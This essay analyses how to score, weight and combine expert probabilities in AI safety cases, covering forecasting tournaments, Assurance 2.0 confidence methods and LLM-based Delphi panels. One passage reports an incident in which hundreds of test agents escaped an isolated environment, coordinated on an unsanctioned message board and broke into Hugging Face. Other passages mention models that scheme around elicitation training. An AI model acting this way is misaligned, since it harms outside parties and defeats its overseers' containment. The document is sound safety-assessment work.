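In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields answered questions about threats to humanity. The tournament included short-term questions about AI and climate technology, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

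| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters and the domain experts both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. A panel that used only these questions as seeds would have given the domain experts more weight.

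The climate questions would have favoured the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' error was larger. In these examples, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

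If all the seed questions for an AI panel are about how fast AI systems will improve, and progress happens to be fast, people who generally expect rapid progress will score highest. They may know no more than the others about whether a safeguard works.

The direction of the error may also change. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters were biased towards faster progress. Correcting for that bias would have made the 2022 forecasts even worse. Records also accumulate slowly. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the Metaculus tournament in 2019, but by June 2023 only 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously.

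More recent forecasts have been too low again. In late 2025, a panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* forecast how well AI systems would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, solving five of the 15 problems, while the best earlier models had each solved one. The experts were still wrong, but with so few problems, a couple of lucky answers from a model could noticeably change the experts' scores.

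The institute also used the 2022 tournament to test whether short-run accuracy could show whose views on long-term risk to trust. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so weighting forecasters by accuracy would give little guidance on the size of those risks. This doesn't prove that forecasting skill fails to transfer to long-term questions, because nobody knows the right answers to them.

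Individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation and did not require anyone to know which forecaster was best.

### Seed questions for an AI review

The best seed questions for an AI review would be closely related to the safety case itself. For example, all three assessors of the cyber case might predict the results of tests that nobody has run yet, what a red team (a group hired to attack the system) will find, or whether a particular safeguard will hold.

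| Seed question | Field closest to it | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| How many of 20 untrained volunteers will complete a practice attack with the system's help? | Evaluation | End of the trial |
| How many serious ways past the safeguards will a red team find in 30 days? | Security | After 30 days |
| In how many of the next 20 drills will managers shut the system down in time? | Human factors | After the drills |

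The answers to these questions are quantities, so the analyst can score them with the usual version of the Classical Model. But the red team's count will also depend on the team's skill and funding, and managers may behave differently in a drill. An assessor with friends at the developer may hear results early. The panel should therefore fix its questions and collect the answers before anyone runs the tests, and the developer should not be able to cancel a test to avoid an awkward result.

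Assessors can also be scored on forecasts of public measurements. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists forecast near-term progress on METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Anyone can check such forecasts, but they mainly test whether people can predict AI capabilities.

A safety panel could ask assessors who disagree about the claim under review to find the questions whose answers would most change their views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts did this for AI risk, looking for questions that would resolve by 2030. The concerned group had put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Some questions that seem relevant are less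 useful for this purpose. METR (2025) reports that experts and superforecasters would barely change their estimates of the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress if AI systems outperformed people on a set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected that result by 2027. Better-than-human results on month-long projects would raise their estimates.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 gives an example of a resolved safety claim. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Because the agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, an analyst should count this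 as one failed claim about isolation instead of 700.

Suppose three assessors had earlier given probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 to the claim that no agent in the test would reach an outside system. If they started with equal weights and the analyst updated those weights by Bayes' rule after an agent did reach one, the most pessimistic assessor would now have 87 per cent of the total weight. If the isolation then held in eight further tests, with the same three forecasts each time, the most optimistic assessor would have more weight than the most pessimistic. A record of a few claims like this would be too unstable to decide whose opinion to follow.

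The wording of the claim would also affect the scores. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. An assessor who had predicted that no agent would try to steal the answers could therefore claim to have been right, even though the isolation had failed.

Finally, a failure can affect the scores only if somebody notices it. The attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If an analyst at OpenAI had scored the claim on 13 July, the assessor who gave 0.99 might have received the best score.

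## Combining judgements across the parts of a safety case

A safety case contains many claims, so a review has to combine judgements across both assessors and claims. When assessors give a probability only for the top claim, each has already combined the claims privately, and nobody else can check how. The decision-maker can instead ask for a probability for each leaf claim. That shows her where the assessors disagree, but she then has to choose whether to combine across assessors or across claims first.

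### Assessors first or claims first

Suppose a system is safe only if two independent claims are both true. One assessor gives each claim a probability of 0.99, and another gives each 0.60. If the decision-maker averages the assessors' figures claim by claim, she gets 0.795 for each and a product of 0.632. If she instead multiplies each assessor's figures first, she gets 0.980 and 0.360, which average 0.670.

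The gap is small for two claims but grows with the number of claims. With ten claims and the same two assessors, averaging first gives 0.10 and multiplying first gives 0.46.

Whether the decision-maker should multiply or average first depends on whether an assessor who is right about one claim is also likely to be right about the other. Suppose only one of the two assessors is right about each claim, and each is equally likely to be right. If the same assessor must be right about both claims, she should multiply first, which gives 0.670. If who is right about one claim is independent of who is right about the other, she should average first, which gives 0.632. A disagreement between a general optimist and a general pessimist is closer to the first case, and one between specialists from unrelated fields is closer to the second. A meta-expert could tell her which case applies.

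Multiplying first doesn't always give the higher result. If one assessor gives the claims 0.99 and 0.60 and the other gives them 0.60 and 0.99, averaging first still gives 0.632, but multiplying first gives 0.594. With the original figures and a logarithmic pool, multiplying first also gives the lower result, 0.840 compared with 0.854 for pooling each claim first.

Votes can produce a starker conflict. Suppose a case needs all three of its leaf claims to hold, and each of three assessors rejects a different one and accepts the other two. Each leaf claim gets two votes out of three, so a panel that votes claim by claim accepts the case. But every assessor thinks the case fails, so a panel that votes on the top claim rejects it unanimously. A panel should decide before anyone reports whether to combine judgements on the leaf claims or on the top claim, or it should calculate the result both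 ways and check whether the verdict changes.

### One specialist for each claim

The panel could avoid pooling by letting each specialist judge the claims in their own field. The table gives invented figures for three leaf claims in the cyber case. Multiplying each assessor's figures together gives roughly their figure for the top claim (0.95, 0.90 or 0.60).

| Leaf claim | Security | Evaluation | Human factors |
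|---|---|---|---|
| The access controls will keep attackers out | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| The tests would have revealed a dangerous ability | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Managers will shut the system down in time | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.602 |

The order of combination hardly matters here, since averaging first gives 0.816 and multiplying first gives 0.819. The table also shows that almost all of the panel's disagreement is about the shutdown, which was not visible in the three top-level figures.

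If the security specialist decides the first claim, the evaluation specialist the second and the human-factors specialist the third, the result is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.614. This seems better than averaging, where two people with no special knowledge of managers outweigh the one who has it. However, someone has to decide which field each claim belongs to.

In the argument that Barrett and colleagues examine, the evidence for a prompt shutdown is a successful test of the emergency protocol and a claim that the test represents real conditions. Either an evaluation specialist or a human-factors specialist could reasonably judge the shutdown claim, since it concerns both testing and managers. Assigning it to the evaluation specialist raises the result from 0.614 to 0.912, above a threshold of 0.90. The person who assigns the claim therefore decides whether the case passes, without stating a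 probability.

The developer shouldn't decide which assessor judges which claims, since it wants the case to pass. The assessors know their own fields best, but an assessor can gain influence by claiming more of the case. The decision-maker has the authority to divide the work, but she may not understand the claims well enough to do it properly. She could publish the list of claims before the assessors see the evidence and let each assessor say which ones they are competent to judge. If the evaluation and human-factors specialists both asked for the shutdown claim, she would have to combine 0.98 and 0.66. Averaging them to 0.82 would give 0.763 for the whole case. Nobody would have ranked the assessors, but she would again face the problem of how to pool their judgements.

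Some claims don't clearly belong to any one specialist, such as the claim that the listed safeguards are enough together. There may also be no suitable expert to assign. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a shortage of experts and a lack of people with expertise in both AI development and the areas at risk. Finally, if a panel of three divides the claims, only one person judges each claim. If the security specialist has missed an attack, there is no second opinion on that claim to lower the 0.98.

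### Carrying confidence up the argument

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they require each step of reasoning to be deductive, so that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. A step usually needs a side-claim to meet this requirement. For example, an argument that deals with a list of hazards one by one needs a side-claim that the list is complete.

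Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much each piece of evidence has contributed. An assessor may give a claim a probability of 0.90 because of a test, or may have already given it 0.88 before seeing the test. They therefore compare the probability before and after the evidence, much as a supra-Bayesian decision-maker would. They calculate confidence in the top claim only after reviewers have accepted both the logic and the weight of the evidence.

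They offer two ways to do this. The product method multiplies the confidence in all the subclaims, including any side-claim:

confidence in the claim = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts, where each dᵢ is 1 − cᵢ:

doubt about the claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The three specialists' figures of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.66 multiply to 0.614. Their doubts of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.34 sum to 0.41, so the second method gives a confidence of at least 0.59.

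Only the product method assumes that the claims are independent, although Barrett and colleagues say that both methods do. The sum of doubts is a valid upper limit on the probability that at least one claim is false, however the claims are related, and it is exact when no two of them can be false together. If two claims each have a probability of 0.90, the probability that both are true lies between 0.80, when they never fail together, and 0.90, when they always do. If they are independent, it is 0.81, close to the bottom of that range.

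Bloomfield and Rushby defend multiplying the probabilities on different grounds. They argue that an assessor who judges one claim in a sound argument assumes the rest of the argument is true. The assessor's figure is then a conditional probability, and multiplying conditional probabilities is correct even if the claims are related. A panel could make this explicit by asking the human-factors specialist how likely a prompt shutdown is if the monitoring works as described. The answer might be higher than 0.66, because a developer that monitors well may also take emergencies seriously. But the specialist would have to judge how a claim in another field bears on their own, which is close to the kind of judgement the panel had no meta-expert to make.

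### Numbers for comparison only

Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the resulting figures mean little in absolute terms. They intended the figures for comparing different arguments about the same system, or different parts of one argument. Their earlier report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), recommends the figures mainly for less critical systems, where a developer may accept lower confidence in return for less work, and for examining residual doubts.

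Multiplying the confidence figures for the leaf claims ignores how the argument is structured. Ten leaf claims at 0.99 give 0.904 whether the developer arranges them in two steps or five. Deleting one of the ten raises the result to 0.914, although the case now has less support. A developer who splits each claim into two to examine it more carefully may end up with 20 claims at 0.99 and a confidence of only 0.818. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that deleting a necessary claim breaks the logic of the argument, and that someone should then reassess the remaining figures. They also let users adjust the results by hand. This is sensible, but the final number then depends as much on the adjustment as on the calculation.

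These problems have less effect on comparisons between parts of the case. On the human-factors specialist's figures, making the access controls certain to work would raise confidence in the whole case only from 0.602 to 0.627. Raising confidence in the shutdown from 0.66 to 0.90 would raise confidence in the whole case to 0.821. The specialist may be too pessimistic about everything, but the developer would probably still learn which part to work on first.

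In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their paper saying they no longer recommended either method for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) presents their replacement, which takes account of why a claim has several subclaims. Some deal with different circumstances, while others support the same conclusion in different ways. Suppose that testing and an automated inspection of the code each give 0.90 confidence that a program is free of a certain fault. Multiplying these gives 0.81, so the second check appears to lower confidence. In the new method, combining diverse evidence can raise confidence, and the older calculations remain for the steps they suit. Assessors still have to judge how independent and diverse the subclaims are.

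### Seven components at 99.3 per cent

Barrett and colleagues applied the two older methods to a small part of the cyber case. The claim was that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. It rested on three leaf claims:

- monitoring detects every new attack within one day
- staff revise the safety case within five days of detection
- the developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false

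Each of the three leaf claims had evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, and another side-claim connected the leaf claims to the conclusion. Seven components therefore needed a probability.

They first tried illustrative figures between 0.6 and 0.9. The product was about 0.17. The doubts summed to 1.5, which would mean a confidence below zero, so they rounded it up to zero. They then worked backwards from a target of 95 per cent and assumed equal confidence p in every component:

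p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 0.9929

Either way, each component needs about 99.3 per cent. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, especially for claims about what people will do, and they point out that the complete case is much larger. With 70 components, each would need about 99.93 per cent.

Small calibration errors also compound across components. If an assessor states 99.3 per cent for each of the seven components, but such claims are true only 95 per cent of the time, the product of the seven probabilities falls from 0.95 to 0.70. Few assessors have a long enough record to reveal such an error.

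The requirement is less severe if the components tend to succeed or fail together. Barrett and colleagues note that monitoring, revision and shutdown may share a budget, a team and the same research. If the seven components were always either all true or all false, 95 per cent confidence in each would be enough. The argument also requires more than its conclusion needs. If detection took two days but revision only three, the developer could still take the system offline on the sixth day, even though the first leaf claim was false. Barrett and colleagues warn that their result applies to an argument in which every claim is necessary and independent, and that several different lines of support for one claim might give more confidence.

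### Fifty copies of one model

Barrett and colleagues built their automated Delphi panel from 50 GPT-4o-mini instances to get probabilities for leaf claims. They assigned the instances 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and used a high randomness setting to vary the answers.

Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. All had appeared after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus forecasters and had a better calibration score, although the forecasters had more recent information. This result is encouraging, but a well-calibrated panel can still be uninformative, and Barrett and colleagues claim only preliminary confidence in the method.

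Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters in the cyber case would hold up. The panel gave seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent, including 67 per cent for the worry that developers have a reason not to shut a system down. It gave 19 per cent to the eighth, that models scheme and get round the extra training meant to draw out their abilities. If the eight were independent, the chance that none held would be about one in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of these defeaters by improving the case.

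Ten runs of the process for each defeater gave standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points. Someone else could therefore reproduce the figures, which is useful when a developer disputes them, but the process could be making the same error every time. It is also a little suspicious that seven very different defeaters received such similar figures. They may be equally likely, or the model may give a probability of about two in three to any defeater that sounds plausible. We can't tell which, because the questions have no known answers to check the figures against.

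The final weighting is another difficulty. Each instance's weight is one divided by the standard deviation of its answers across the rounds, and the table uses the same formula for the human panel after two rounds.

| Assessor | First answer | Second answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security specialist | 0.95 | 0.94 | 62.5% |
| Evaluation specialist | 0.90 | 0.88 | 31.25% |
| Human-factors specialist | 0.60 | 0.70 | 6.25% |

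The weighted average of the second answers is 0.906, which passes the threshold, while their plain average is 0.84. The human-factors specialist loses most of their weight for changing their answer, though they may have changed it because they learned about an automatic cut-off from a colleague. If an assessor never changed their answer, their standard deviation would be zero and the formula would fail.

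Barrett and colleagues found that the panel tended to be wrong more often on questions where its members disagreed, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. This is a reason to distrust a panel's answer when its members are far apart, but it doesn't show that the steadiest member is the most accurate.

The 50 instances also all ran the same model, so differences in their steadiness must have come largely from their assigned roles and from chance. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, all 50 together would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent assessors.

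### What newer models have added

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested this kind of panel with five newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each panel had five members, each with a different invented background, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. The researchers used three public benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one success rate at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the others.

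The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The estimates became much worse when Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and the benchmarks, which suggests that the models were using what they knew about the agents. The ranges that panel members considered plausible contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases.

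Lorenz and Fritz also measured how much the choice of model mattered. On questions about ransomware, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panel members had seen one another's reasons, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. Adding personas to one model therefore adds little diversity, and the agreement they reach is mostly an effect of the procedure. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging an estimate's uncertainty from first-round answers and from disagreement between models.

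Different models can make the same mistake. One ransomware question was about the amount victims pay, and it gave both the average amount paid and the share of victims who pay. In both the GPT-5.1 and the Opus 4.1 panels, four of the five members started by multiplying the two figures, which answers a different question. Averaging the ten estimates wouldn't have revealed this error, which the researchers found by reading the members' reasons. After they reworded the question, the estimates moved much closer to those of human experts.

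The human experts in that comparison came from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), on which Barrett also worked. There, a panel of simulated experts gave probabilities within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its answers were less varied and less coherent. The human experts' answers implied that risk rises steadily as AI systems manage harder tasks, while the simulated experts' answers sometimes implied that a system that could do a harder task would help attackers less. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar combination of simulated experts and a human panel that follows the IDEA protocol.

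These studies pool experts' probabilities about advanced AI, but the pooled figures are inputs to a model of risk, such as estimates of how much an AI system would help a ransomware group, rather than assessors' verdicts on whether a developer's safety case succeeds. Success rates on hacking tasks are also easier to check than claims about whether executives will keep a promise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls the results for simulated experts promising, but notes that benchmarks comparing human and AI forecasters have not yet covered the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

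### Objections to the arithmetic

Safety researchers have proposed many other ways to calculate confidence in an argument. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of them in 2017. Five used networks of conditional probabilities, five used Dempster's rule or related ideas, and two used other methods. Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' own examples and showed that all 12 methods could produce implausible results.

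Dempster's rule can give a probability of 1 to a cause that both assessors thought very unlikely. Suppose one assessor gives a probability of 0.99 that the software caused an incident and 0.01 that the hardware did. Another gives 0.99 to the staff and 0.01 to the hardware. The hardware is the only cause that both consider possible, so the rule discards their conflicting judgements and gives the hardware a probability of 1.

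Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods failed because they tried to check an argument's logic and measure confidence in it at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, people check the logic first. Bloomfield and Rushby say their 2025 method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but that is their own assessment. Other researchers are still developing alternatives. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives each part of an argument separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, much as Lohn proposes for experts on AI catastrophe.

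Most of the practitioners in the interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite also viewed quantitative methods negatively. One common worry is that numbers look more precise than the judgements behind them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this can be disastrous. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, engineers were seriously concerned about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made a catastrophe look very unlikely. Words can mislead too. During the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure.

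Critics also doubt that people can judge probabilities at all. In one experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the interpretation that people were reasonably judging how well the description supports each statement. If so, an assessor who gives 0.95 to a whole safety case may also mean that the evidence supports it well, and nobody should multiply or average that figure as if it were a probability. Asking about the leaf claims separately at least lets the decision-maker check whether the assessor's answers are consistent.

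Barrett and colleagues defend quantification more modestly. They found credible numbers hard to obtain, but thought the work of producing them could improve the safety case. For example, someone choosing between 0.66 and 0.98 for the shutdown claim has to think about what would happen in an emergency.

### Recording a low figure as a defeater

The decision-maker can also ask why one figure is so low, and treat the reason as part of the argument. In Assurance 2.0, anyone who doubts a claim can attach a defeater to it, which may at first be only a note that something seems wrong. Someone must then investigate the defeater and either dismiss it or make it specific. Until then, the claim and every claim above it count as unsupported.

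The human-factors specialist's 0.66 would become a defeater such as "managers will delay a shutdown because it costs money", attached to the claim that the emergency test represents real conditions. The developer could refute it with evidence, for instance by showing that an automatic cut-off works without the managers. If the defeater holds, the developer has to change the case or the system. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions. The only alternative is to accept the defeater as a residual doubt, after showing that its risk is small enough, both alone and combined with the other accepted doubts.

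This works even if nobody knows how good the specialist is. A good reason from a poorly calibrated assessor still needs an answer, and the other assessors can't outvote it. Averaging would have kept some of the specialist's pessimism but lost the explanation. Outsiders may be especially useful because they are less eager to confirm that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system for which an external review found a risk of accidental launch.

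Someone must still decide whether the developer has answered the defeater. Letting the specialist decide alone gives one person a veto, while a developer who decides can dismiss the objection freely. The decision-maker can ask the other assessors, but they work in other fields and may not know whether the answer is good. Still, judging one argument about a cut-off is easier than judging a person's general reliability, and outsiders can check the evidence.

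A hostile assessor could also delay a system by raising dozens of defeaters. Barrett and colleagues propose a score for deciding which to investigate first:

priority = (probability that the defeater holds + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

The decision-maker can give the three quantities different weights. With equal weights and illustrative figures, the worry that monitoring would miss an attack scored (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38, and the worry about managers scored (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85. The gains, 0.08 and 0.03, are so small that they barely affect the ranking, so a decision-maker who cares about them should give them more weight. The scores only set the order in which to address the defeaters, and every defeater still has to be resolved.

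Some assessors may be unable to explain a low figure. An experienced engineer can feel uneasy about a design without knowing why, and a rule that counted only stated reasons would ignore that feeling, even though it may be useful evidence. A developer may also answer every stated reason while the assessors all miss the same flaw, so a case with no open defeaters can still be wrong.

It's therefore worth asking for the probabilities again once the developer has replied. Suppose the evidence about the cut-off persuades the human-factors specialist to raise their probability for the shutdown claim from 0.66 to 0.90. Their figure for the whole case becomes 0.821, still below the threshold, so the decision-maker should ask them what doubts remain. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that reviewers finish with a "sentencing statement", which sets out how they understand the system, what they think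 of the case and what they have decided. If the specialist can't say more, the statement can record every assessor's figure, including the 0.821, and the decision-maker's reasons for accepting or rejecting the case despite the disagreement.
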